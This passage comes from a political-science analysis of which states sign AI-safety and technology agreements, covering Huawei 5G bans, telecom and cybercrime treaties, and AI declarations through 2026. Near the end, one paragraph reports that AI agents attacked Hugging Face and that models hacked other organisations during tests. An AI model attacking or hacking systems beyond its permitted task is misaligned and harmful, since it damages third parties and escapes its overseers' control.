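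None of the study's models includes the leader, the governing party or a measure of democracy, so the study cannot rule out elite choice. Hungary and Poland both belonged to NATO and the EU, but Hungary scored 1 and Poland 4. Viktor Orbán's government had courted Chinese investment, while Poland's government wanted more American troops in the country. Poland also had more reason to fear Russia, so the contrast does not prove that elites made the difference. But a model that omits elites would attribute the whole difference to security ties. The data also cover only one point in time, so they cannot show whether positions changed when governments did.

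*Technology War Frontier* (Li, 2024), a University of Chicago master's thesis, likewise linked 5G policy to arms supplies from the great powers. Li planned to control for whether states were democratic or authoritarian, which would help but would not capture differences between elected governments.

### Restricting Huawei without saying so

*Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) examines Japan, Britain and Germany, three American allies that also wanted to protect their trade with China. All three reduced Huawei's role while avoiding a single, explicit decision to exclude it.

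Japan acted first, announcing on 10 December 2018 that government purchasing would consider security risks as well as price. Within days the main phone companies said they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks. The communications ministry then told companies applying for radio frequencies to "pay attention to" the purchasing rules. The ministry allocated frequencies itself, so it did not need a law. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told parliament in 2019 that the policy targeted no company or country and was not a response to any American demand. Christie and colleagues still scored Japan as a full ban, which is reasonable if we care about conduct, though Japan made no public commitment to a ban.

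Germany split the decision on Huawei into several smaller ones. Chancellor Angela Merkel wanted to keep the company in the market, and in February 2019 her cabinet agreed not to exclude it. The foreign ministry, the intelligence service, her Social Democratic coalition partners and some of her own party's legislators disagreed. In April 2021 parliament passed a law that lets the interior ministry judge suppliers on political grounds, including whether a foreign government controls them. Merkel had tried to keep the political test out of the law. German officials took American threats to withhold intelligence seriously, but many Germans thought the US ambassador heavy-handed and remembered that the United States had spied on German officials.

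Krolikowski and Hall chose these cases to develop the idea of a non-decision, and say they did not design the comparison to isolate American influence. Because every country in it belongs to the American alliance system, the comparison can't show how much the alliance mattered. It does show why a government might ban a company without announcing it. Australia banned Huawei openly and suffered Chinese trade retaliation, whereas Japan's unannounced ban drew no major pressure from Beijing.

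Friis and Lysne (2021), in *Huawei, 5G and Security*, argue that European governments accepted the American case against Chinese 5G equipment but largely rejected the wider portrayal of China as a threat. Washington wanted them to accept both, so pressure alone does not explain why they accepted only the first. Friis and Lysne point to the technology. Many other services were likely to depend on 5G, which made spying or sabotage more dangerous than on older networks. EU members still diverged significantly despite having a common "Toolbox" of 5G measures, according to Rühlig (2025).

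### Britain's reversal in 2020

In January 2020, Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of Britain's 5G network, outside its most sensitive core. Pompeo urged Johnson to ban the company altogether, and President Trump reportedly did the same by phone, but neither persuaded him. In July, the same government told operators to stop installing Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by 2027.

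In between, in May, the United States announced a rule that would cut Huawei off from American chip technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would therefore have to redesign its products around other components, a change that would make them less secure and harder to check. Meanwhile, a rebellion was growing among Johnson's own legislators. In the spring, 38 Conservatives backed a failed amendment to exclude Huawei by 2023, and by late May the rebels and their supporters numbered about 50.

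Those 12 extra votes could erase the government's majority. Johnson had won a majority of 80 in December 2019, and each Conservative who votes with the opposition reduces it by two. If every other member voted with their party, 38 rebels would cut the majority to 4, while 50 would turn it into a deficit of 20.

By the simplest test, American pressure caused the reversal, because the same government changed its policy after its patron changed the external conditions. But an elite includes the supporters a leader needs, and many of them had also turned against the policy. Johnson's chief of staff, Eddie Lister, told a Huawei lobbyist, "There's an American concern and a parliamentary concern," according to leaked minutes that Krolikowski and Hall quote. He said some of the legislators were Atlanticists, while others objected to China's conduct over Covid, Hong Kong or human rights. Only the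 Atlanticists' motives clearly had much to do with the United States.

The American chip rule affected Huawei's products everywhere, yet Germany did not ban them in 2020, and its 2021 law named no company. The rule alone was therefore not enough to produce a ban in an allied country. Britain faced somewhat different pressure, however, because it had more to lose as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership with the United States.

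The chip rule probably determined when Britain reversed its decision and gave ministers a technical reason for doing so. Johnson would still have faced likely defeat in parliament without the rule, but he might have delayed, as Merkel did, if there had been no rebels. Either cause might have been enough, so the case doesn't favour one explanation over the other as clearly as the dates suggest.

Domestic institutions also affect who gets to choose. Calcara (2023), in *From Quiet to Noisy Politics*, compares Britain and France, where the executive dominates, with Italy and the Netherlands, where governments depend more on fragmented coalitions. Calcara argues that once the Huawei question became controversial, the British and French governments took control of it, while the Italian and Dutch governments left more of it to the companies because coalition partners could not easily agree. Calcara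 is explaining how the decision was made and does not claim to predict which governments would restrict Huawei.

### The telecommunications vote of 2012

A government that restricts a supplier has to enforce its decision at home. The internet rules that states negotiate are more like AI declarations, because signing them usually changes little at first.

In December 2012, diplomats from 151 states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on how national networks connect. They disagreed over whether the treaty should give governments and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that hosted the talks, a larger role in running the internet. New America's *Visualizing Swing States in the Global Internet Governance Debate* (2014) reports that 89 states signed and 55 publicly refused. Russia, China and Iran signed. The United States,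 most other rich democracies, India, Mongolia and Peru refused, according to GPPi's *The Future Internet World Order* (2014).

Both the text and the way delegates adopted it contributed to the split. ITU members normally decide by consensus, but an African proposal on states' right of access to telecommunications passed by a vote of 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted that nobody could be sure what this right meant. In a separate analysis, the Internet Governance Project attributed the refusals mainly to the use of voting and to a non-binding resolution that encouraged states to discuss internet issues at the ITU. Governments that dislike an institution may therefore reject a text because of the role it implies for that institution, even when the text imposes no new duty.

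Security ties only roughly predicted which states signed the treaty. South Korea and Turkey, both American allies, signed it although Washington refused, while Belarus, Russia's close ally, refused it. In *Tipping the Scale*, Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus (2014) studied such states to identify those that might decide future disputes. They left out most members of the two obvious camps, as well as the poorest and smallest states, leaving 54, from which they chose 30 "swing states". Thirteen had refused the treaty without belonging to the main Western groupings, and five had signed it despite belonging to a body committed to an open internet. They picked the other twelve using indicators such as internet access, civil society and the size of the technology sector.

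Maurer and Morgus's list is useful for diplomats but doesn't show what makes a state swing. They sorted the states by regime type and membership of Western organisations, so the list can't be used as evidence that those characteristics caused the votes. In a follow-up, *The Digital Deciders*, Morgus, Woolbright and Sherman (2018) expected the future of the internet to depend at least as much on domestic developments in undecided states as on anything else. The forecast is reasonable, but they sorted states in a similar way. RUSI's *Competing for the Middle Ground in Internet Governance* adds that these states' motives are often unclear and may be economic, social or political.

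Brazil's behaviour suggests that a shock can shift such a state's position without a change of leader. Brazil signed in 2012 under President Dilma Rousseff. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, her government hosted a conference that brought companies and civil society into the debate, which New America read as a sign that Brazil was reconsidering its position.

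### Two cybercrime treaties

States have two global options for cooperating against cybercrime. The older is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, in force since 2004. It had 81 ratifications as of 2025, including several from outside Europe, according to the Wikipedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States is a party to it, but Russia and China are not.

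The UN General Assembly adopted the newer convention in December 2024. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 parties signed, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 95 signatories, including the EU, but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. After the Hanoi signing, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime predicted that reaching 40 "should not take long".

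Alliances with great powers do not neatly predict which states signed the treaty. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea signed, but so did Britain, Australia, France and Poland. Japan, South Korea and the United States have not. This is a weak test of American pressure, because the United States has given its allies no clear position to follow. After the signing in Hanoi, the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty".

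Ideology doesn't explain the list of signatories well either. Ten Latin American governments from across the political spectrum signed in Hanoi. Argentina and Mexico, whose presidents Javier Milei and Claudia Sheinbaum have little in common politically, have not signed. Police and prosecutors under most kinds of government probably want help with cross-border investigations.

A comparison of the swing states of 2012 with the current signatories suggests that governments judge such texts separately.

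| Position on the 2012 treaty | Swing states | Signed the UN cybercrime convention by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 13 | 7 |
| Signed | 17 | 12 |

States that signed the 2012 treaty were somewhat more likely to sign the second one, but with only 30 states the difference could easily be due to chance. India, Peru and the Philippines refused the first treaty and signed the second, while South Korea, Mexico and Singapore did the reverse.

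Signature dates are also an unreliable guide to changes of policy, and a researcher who relied on them would probably identify several that never happened. Of the 23 parties that signed after Hanoi, 13, including India, Indonesia, Norway and the Netherlands, did so between 22 and 25 September 2026, when many leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The Treaty Database also records Germany's signature in June and Canada's in July. The signing period ends on 31 December 2026, so a convenient ceremony and an approaching deadline may explain the timing better than an election or a foreign threat.

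All three states that have ratified the convention did so under authoritarian governments with few domestic opponents able to block it. A state can still limit what it accepts when it ratifies, and all three rejected the convention's procedure for settling disputes between members. Qatar also refused to be bound by three other articles, which it considered contrary to Islamic law and its national legislation.

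### Which findings depend on buying equipment

The link between the presence of American troops and hostility to Huawei depends heavily on the fact that Huawei sells network equipment. Washington could argue that Chinese equipment in an ally's network endangered shared secrets, and could threaten to stop sharing them. Endorsing a declaration on AI safety creates no such risk, so security ties should have less influence on declarations than on 5G decisions, unless a patron makes the declaration a priority.

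Past purchases also limited what governments could do about Huawei. Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (2019) pointed out that Australia and the United States could take a hard line because their networks had been largely free of the company's equipment since 2012, while Britain had used it since 2005. Deutsche Telekom estimated that replacing Huawei equipment in its German network would take five years and cost €3 billion. Signing a summit text does not require a government to remove any technology. But if ministries and companies come to rely on one country's AI models or chips, they would face a similarly slow and expensive replacement if a later rule excluded those suppliers.

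Legislators would have similar influence over only some AI commitments. The MPs who rebelled against Johnson had power because they could force a vote on a law. Opponents of an AI treaty or a domestic law on AI suppliers would have a similar opportunity, but opponents of a summit declaration usually would not.

The findings on internet and cybercrime rules apply more directly, because those governments were also responding to a text. They suggest that objections to an institution or a procedure can keep states from joining an agreement that demands little, and that allies often disagree when their patron does not insist. They also show that states can take a long time to ratify what they have signed. With AI declarations, the greater risk is probably that a government will announce a commitment in public and change nothing at home, the opposite of Japan's approach to Huawei.

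## Which states signed AI safety texts from 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued six prominent declarations on AI and its safety, plus one on military AI that is included for comparison. None is legally binding. The numbers below count only states, not the EU or other organisations. Specificity is "low" if signatories agreed on principles or on a view of the risks, "medium" if they listed practical steps but left themselves free not to take them, and "high" if they promised steps and an outsider could check whether they completed them. These ratings are rough, and another reader could reasonably rate a text one level higher or lower.

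| Text | Date | Main content | Specificity | States | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Shared view of frontier AI's opportunities and risks | Low | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Cooperation on frontier AI risks, including possible risk thresholds | Low | 27 | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI; support for a UN panel and dialogue | Low | About 60 | No | Yes |
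| Pathways to Action (military comparison case) | February 2026 | Legal reviews, testing, training and audit trails for military AI | Medium | 35, later 45 | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation | Low | 86, later 89 | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control | September 2026 | Mandatory testing, incident reporting, a possible international institution | Medium | 20, later 21 | No | No |
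| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Published test results, shutdown mechanisms, protection for whistleblowers | High | 9 | No | No |

Most of these lists grew after the signing ceremony, which is largely why published totals differ. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February, before Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised the total to 91. According to The Brussels Times, two of the 88 were organisations, so the number of states rose from 86 to 89. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) also gives 89. The summit's own list of 87 states probably dates from between those two counts.

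The first list of signatories, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names but only 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and another signatory heads the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Early press coverage named six. Nine companies also signed. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the same text, published by the French presidency under another title.

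### Does specificity predict who signs?

The four vague texts attracted about 51 states on average, and the three more specific ones about 25. This difference is weak support for the textual explanation, because with only seven texts, one unusually large summit can produce most of it. Without New Delhi, the average for vague texts falls to 38. Bletchley and Seoul each had fewer signatories than the military text.

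Two texts that governments considered within two weeks in February 2026 allow a closer comparison. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reported that 35 of the 85 states (41%) attending a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on military AI on 5 February. Eighty-six states then supported a much vaguer text in New Delhi, including the United States and China, neither of which had signed in A Coruña. Very few governments or alliances can have changed in that time, so if leaders' preferences or outside pressure caused the difference, it was because the two texts prompted different preferences or pressure.

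The military text came from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. REAIM (2026) invites states to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, train the people who operate them and keep audit trails. It also suggests that each government appoint an official to coordinate its work on responsible military AI. These are identifiable actions, though the drafters softened many of them with "encourage", "consider" or "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

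The 41% figure counts only the first day's signatures. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 states. If all of them attended the summit, the share would be 53%. There is no equivalent figure for New Delhi, but we can compare both texts by their share of the UN's 193 members. New Delhi has 46% and the military text 23%, so the difference is still large.

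The two texts differ in subject as well as specificity, and governments are more protective of their armed forces than of civilian software. Earlier REAIM summits help separate the effects of these two differences. In 2023 and 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed vaguer texts on military AI. New Delhi's text had 89 signatures, which suggests that the military subject reduced the number of signatures by about 29. The 2026 list has 45 states, which suggests that greater specificity reduced the number by about 15 more.

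This rough calculation attributes to specificity everything that changed between 2024 and 2026, including the American government and the tensions between Washington and its European allies, which delegates also blamed for some states' reluctance. The true effect of specificity could therefore easily be smaller than 15. Using the signing-day figure, which leaves out late signatures, would have raised the estimate to 25.

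Of the EU's 27 members, only Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia did not endorse the military text, and the first four border Russia. Finland is the only EU member bordering Russia that endorsed it. Balance-of-threat theory could explain this pattern, since a government that fears an attack has more reason to avoid restrictions on its weapons. But the four border states that did not endorse it also rely heavily on American protection, so patron-client theory fits equally well.

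However, Ukraine signed while at war with Russia, and Norway, which borders Russia, signed too. The pattern is also weaker evidence because nobody predicted it, and some governments may be missing from the list only because they did not attend. Estonia and Latvia later endorsed the Call for Control even though the United States did not, so if deference to the United States kept them off the military list, it did not extend to civilian AI.

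### A more specific text with new signatories

The two texts of late 2026 fit a simple rule about specificity less easily. In the Call for Control, leaders asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. These requests are mostly directed at others. The leaders set no deadline and, as the Hindustan Times pointed out, did not specify the capability thresholds that would bring governments together.

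The Paris signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments. Policymakers committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training. An outsider could check whether most of these measures exist, but none has a deadline.

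Fewer states signed the Paris text than the Call, as its greater specificity would predict. Yet Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris after staying off the Call's first list of signatories. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) had named all three among the Call's notable absentees. Sierra Leone also appears only on the Paris list.

One possible reason is the proposed institution. The Paris signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", while the Call proposed that UN members consider a body with particular functions. A similar objection kept some states out of the 2012 telecommunications treaty. A French invitation may also have mattered, especially to a government that had never considered the Call closely.

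Fifteen of the Call's 20 original states are missing from the Paris list. Neither document shows that all of them had a chance to sign in Paris. Dividing nine signatures by the number of states in the world would therefore measure who was invited as much as how much the text appealed to states.

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration about frontier AI (UK government, 2023). The opening of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which hardly any government would deny. The next day's statement on safety testing was narrower, and fewer countries joined it. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China. However, this statement records the outcome of one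 session with AI companies, and if the hosts left China out of that session, its absence from the list doesn't show that it refused to join.

Specific commitments probably do most to deter the states whose developers would bear the burden. The United States and China each joined three of the four vague texts and none of the three more specific ones. All three specific texts date from 2026, but both governments also endorsed the New Delhi text that year, so a general turn against AI agreements is a less likely explanation. The pattern can't show whether leaders in Washington and Beijing disliked the constraints themselves or worried that the other country would ignore them.

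### Votes at the United Nations

A General Assembly vote avoids the problem of selective invitations because every member state in good financial standing can take part. The Assembly established its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to Minkara, and appointed the panel's members in February 2026.

The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, and Russia and China voted alongside America's allies, Inquirer reported. Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea also joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, according to the United Nations record. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Costa Rica had helped lead negotiations on the resolution that created the panel, and by June it had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

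The US government voted against the UN panel in the same month that it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and it cannot restrict companies or inspect models. Because the American objection concerned the UN's mandate, the vote is better evidence of the government's view of the UN than of its view of AI safety.

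The vote is weak evidence that other states support rules. A government could approve 40 experts while opposing mandatory tests, and many would have found it awkward to reject a panel that includes people from their own region. But more states took part than at the summits. The 117 supporters make up 61% of UN members, compared with 46% for New Delhi.

### The American supply-chain declaration

On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. In the version reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories declare that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to economic security. They reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcing their respective policies and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department listed five proposed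 groups, on subjects from AI adoption to supply-chain security hubs. The text has low to medium specificity by the ratings above.

The nine partners' records do not fit well with a theory of exclusive blocs, which predicts that governments that join an American arrangement on economic security will avoid safety texts that Washington has not endorsed. In the table, "no" means only that a state is missing from the published list.

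| Partner state | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Military text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | No | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No |

Five of the nine partners, or 56%, joined one of the two safety texts. The first published lists for those texts contain 24 different states, so 19 of the 183 countries outside the San Francisco group, or about 10%, joined at least one. The partners' rate is more than five times as high. Joining the American initiative evidently did not stop governments from joining safety texts that the United States did not join.

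Most of the partners are rich, have large foreign ministries and take an interest in AI, so they would probably join more AI texts of every kind even without the initiative. Their signatures therefore don't show that the initiative encouraged them. A fair comparison would match each partner with a similar state outside the initiative, but few wealthy technology exporters are outside it.

India, Israel, South Korea and Qatar are on neither safety list, but that is not much evidence for the beginnings of an exclusive American bloc. South Korea endorsed the military text that the United States did not sign, and both South Korea and Israel joined the statement welcoming the UN panel. India helped to host the 2025 Paris summit, whose statement the United States refused to sign. Among the four, only Qatar's absence from the two lists is left to suggest a bloc.

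The result does not depend on choosing these nine partners. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 member states in June, including the United States. Ten of the other 19 later joined the Call or the Paris Declaration. Norway and Finland, which launched the Call, were already Pax Silica members. So was Kazakhstan, whose president endorsed the Call at its launch. Kazakhstan has a security alliance with Russia and a long border with China. The list of San Francisco signatories may also grow. Anews, citing a *Financial Times* interview with an American official, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week. If the three states did so, seven of 12 partners (58%) would have joined a safety text.

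A defender of the bloc theory could fairly object that these memberships don't conflict. A state can call for safety tests without leaving Pax Silica, and the San Francisco signatories did not commit to supporting or opposing an international AI institution. The lists are strong evidence that AI diplomacy has not yet divided into exclusive camps, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a patron made its partners choose.

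The supply-chain agreement is selective and does not include China. A Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" when asked about the signing, according to VOA. Governments could form a bloc over chips and minerals and still cooperate widely on safety, just as NATO members disagree about trade. The bloc theory would gain support if Washington threatened to exclude a partner over a safety text, or if a new member of Pax Silica withdrew its earlier endorsement of one.

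Pax Silica also shows that a state missing from a list of signatories has not necessarily refused to join. When the first members met in Washington in December 2025, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part without signing the declaration, and India was "notably excluded", according to Asia Times. All three had joined by June 2026. A researcher who coded the December list would have recorded the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as refusing, and perhaps India too, although India had no opportunity to refuse.

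### The states outside every initiative

Most debates about blocs concern a few dozen active states. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven states had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) likewise concludes that few states participate continuously in the most significant AI initiatives, and calls the result a deficit of governance in many parts of the world.

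Some of these states have supported later texts. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined any of the seven initiatives, so at least 14 of New Delhi's 89 endorsers must have come from the other 118. By the same arithmetic, at least 42 of the states that voted for the UN panel had joined none of the seven. Many governments missing from the best-known lists will therefore take part when the process is open to everyone. Their earlier absence is weak evidence of their leaders' views or their patrons' wishes.

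Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, used statistics to try to explain participation across all 193 UN members. The study is a blog post that was not peer reviewed, and it measures how active each state was on two General Assembly resolutions, 78/265 on safe AI for sustainable development and 79/239 on military AI. A state earned 1 point for presenting a draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it and 0.25 for adding its name at adoption. Surasky combined these points into a score from 0 to 1, then divided states into two groups, counting those at 0 or 0.25 as barely participating.

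The main model was a decision tree, which sorts states through a series of yes-or-no questions about their characteristics. It put 77.6% of states in the right group. A random forest, which combines many such trees, classified 74.1% correctly. The most useful predictors were digitalisation, electronic government, democracy, the rule of law and readiness for AI. Trade dependence on the United States, China or the EU was less useful, as was membership of groups such as the G20 and BRICS. A tree that used only trade dependence was right 62% of the time.

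These figures look more precise than they are. All three match whole numbers of correct answers out of 58 (45, 43 and 36), and 58 is 30% of 193. Surasky therefore probably held back 58 states to test the models, in which case the main tree classified only nine more states correctly than the trade-only tree. The post also doesn't report how accurate it would be to place every state in the larger group. If 60% of states barely participated, that guess would be nearly as accurate as the trade model and about 18 percentage points less accurate than the main tree.

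Surasky's conclusion that domestic capacity matters most is still plausible. It fits Brazys and Panke's findings on poor states' votes and suggests that many states are absent from AI texts for administrative reasons.

But the study cannot show whether elite choice or geopolitical pressure better explains the rest. It includes trade ties but apparently not alliances, foreign troops or arms supplies, which mattered in the research on Huawei. Its democracy index measures a country's institutions, not which party governs or who supports it. Sponsoring a resolution also differs from accepting a commitment. The United States led the first of the two resolutions, so some sponsors may have wanted mainly to please Washington. To test the rival explanations, a researcher would need to add data on security ties and leaders' sources of support, then examine only the states that the organisers of each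 text had asked to sign.

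## How governments changed position over time

Comparing one government's decisions on several texts holds much of its situation constant, including its wealth, neighbours and institutions. For each pair of decisions, we can ask whether the leader had changed, whether other states had changed the consequences of signing, whether the two texts differed, and whether governments had learned something new about the risks. The best evidence would be a case in which only one of these factors changed. Such cases are rare, but we can often rule out at least one factor because it stayed the same.

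### The United States from Bletchley to New Delhi

Joe Biden's government signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024. At the Seoul summit, it also agreed with ten other governments that their new AI agencies would share information and research (Hemmadi 2024, *AI safety institutes form network*). In September 2024, it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and three weeks later his government refused to sign the Paris summit's statement.

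The president had changed, and so had the subject of the texts. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes that Bletchley had focused on advanced capabilities and extreme risks, and left wider social questions to bodies such as the UN and the G20. The Paris hosts chose to focus on those wider questions. A 30 January draft of their statement, published in Transformer's *Leaked*, barely mentioned AI risks.

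Even so, the change of president probably explains most of the refusal. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the BBC reported that he wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come before safety. But the statement contained hardly any regulation, so fear of rules cannot have been the only reason. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* mentions reports that American officials objected to the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Trump had campaigned against climate and diversity programmes, so many of his supporters, unlike most of Biden's, had reason to dislike both adjectives. Both words appeared in the titles of the draft and the final statement, so any American objections did not persuade the French hosts to drop them.

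Outside pressure is a poor explanation for the refusal, since no foreign government is known to have asked for it. Rivalry with China doesn't explain it either, because Biden's government restricted chip sales to China in 2022 and still signed a declaration alongside China a year later.

A signature can also remain in place after the government that gave it has left office. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the United States among the treaty's 13 signatories as of 11 February 2025, the day the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. A researcher who used only the treaty's list would find no change in American policy.

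In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI plan. In *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu calls the plan "classic technonationalism" because it emphasises American dominance, export controls and cooperation with trusted allies over multilateral bodies. Seven months later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

The difference between the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration best explains the endorsement, since the same president was in office and nobody seems to have pressured him. Unlike the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration gave no role to an international body. His administration rejected global governance and voted against the UN panel that same month, which suggests that such a role was its main objection.

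This rule comes from only a few decisions, and nobody stated it beforehand. It also doesn't explain why the United States stayed out of the military AI text of February 2026, even though that text mostly recommended national measures.

The elite and textual explanations are compatible here. Biden would probably have signed both texts, while Trump's government signed one and refused the Paris text. The election brought in people who objected to UN involvement, and whether their objection applied depended on the text.

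### Did Britain follow Washington in 2025?

Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, is Britain's seventh prime minister in a decade, as the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* notes. Even with so many changes of leader, it is hard to tell from Britain's case whether leaders matter, because other things usually changed at the same time.

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, hosted the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer's Labour Party came to power in July 2024, and in February 2025 his government declined to sign the Paris statement. BusinessCloud links the refusal to the change of party, arguing that Labour had "ditched the cautious approach" of the Conservatives. But Starmer's government had already signed the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It was therefore willing to sign a treaty that could become legally binding, but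 not the non-binding Paris statement. The British election does not explain this difference, because it came before both decisions.

Between the two, Trump had replaced Biden. Starmer's spokesman denied any connection, telling reporters, "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent. Britain's official complaint about national security had some basis, because the draft contained little about risk. However, its complaint about vague governance did not stop it from endorsing the New Delhi declaration a year later.

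The best evidence of American influence comes from Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Starmer. In September 2026 he wrote that Britain has special access to American AI models through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. He gave this access, which Britain could lose, as one reason the government would want to stay in "lock step" with the United States, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. However, he was writing 19 months after the Paris summit and about a different text, the Call for Control. He mentioned no American threat and thought Britain could safely sign it.

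Britain and the United States took the same position on six of eight texts between 2023 and 2026, counting the Council of Europe's convention. This is weaker evidence of British deference than it appears, because the United States joined four of those six, and Britain might have joined them even if it had paid no attention to Washington. The four texts that the United States stayed out of are better evidence of whether Britain defers to it.

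| Text without the United States | Britain |
|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign |
| Military AI text, February 2026 | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not on the published lists |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Signed |

A government that always followed Washington would have stayed out of all four. The military text is especially relevant because Starmer was still prime minister during the summit, although the published list is undated, so Britain may have joined later.

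The claim that Britain followed Washington in 2025 is plausible only in a limited form. Starmer's government seems very unlikely to have refused a French-hosted statement if the United States had signed it. Ministers may have had real doubts about the text but acted on them only because the American refusal meant that Britain would not be alone. Cabinet papers could show whether British officials raised their objections before they knew the American position. Without that evidence, the two influences are hard to separate, as in Britain's reversal on Huawei, when American pressure and domestic objections favoured the same decision.

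### A new prime minister and the incidents of summer 2026

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

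Every government learned of these incidents at about the same time, so the incidents alone cannot explain why governments responded differently. The earlier inequality shows how the same shock can affect governments differently. A leader signs if s(B − C) + P is above zero, where s is how specific the text is, B is its benefit to the leader's supporters, C is its burden and P is the net reward from outside. Suppose s is 0.5, C is 1 and P is 1.2, and the incidents raise B by 1 for every leader.

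| Leader | Before the incidents | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly sceptical (B = −2) | 0.5 × (−3) + 1.2 = −0.3, refuses | 0.5 × (−2) + 1.2 = 0.2, signs |
| Strongly sceptical (B = −4) | 0.5 × (−5) + 1.2 = −1.3, refuses | 0.5 × (−4) + 1.2 = −0.8, refuses |

The shock changes the decision only of the leader who was already close to signing.

Comparing Britain with states that kept their leaders partly separates the effect of the incidents from that of the change of prime minister. Norway, Canada and Singapore had the same prime ministers before and after July, and all three endorsed the Call for Control in September. Britain, which had a new prime minister and the same news, did not. Governments could therefore respond to the incidents without a change of leader, and in Britain the incidents and a new leader together were not enough to produce a signature by September.

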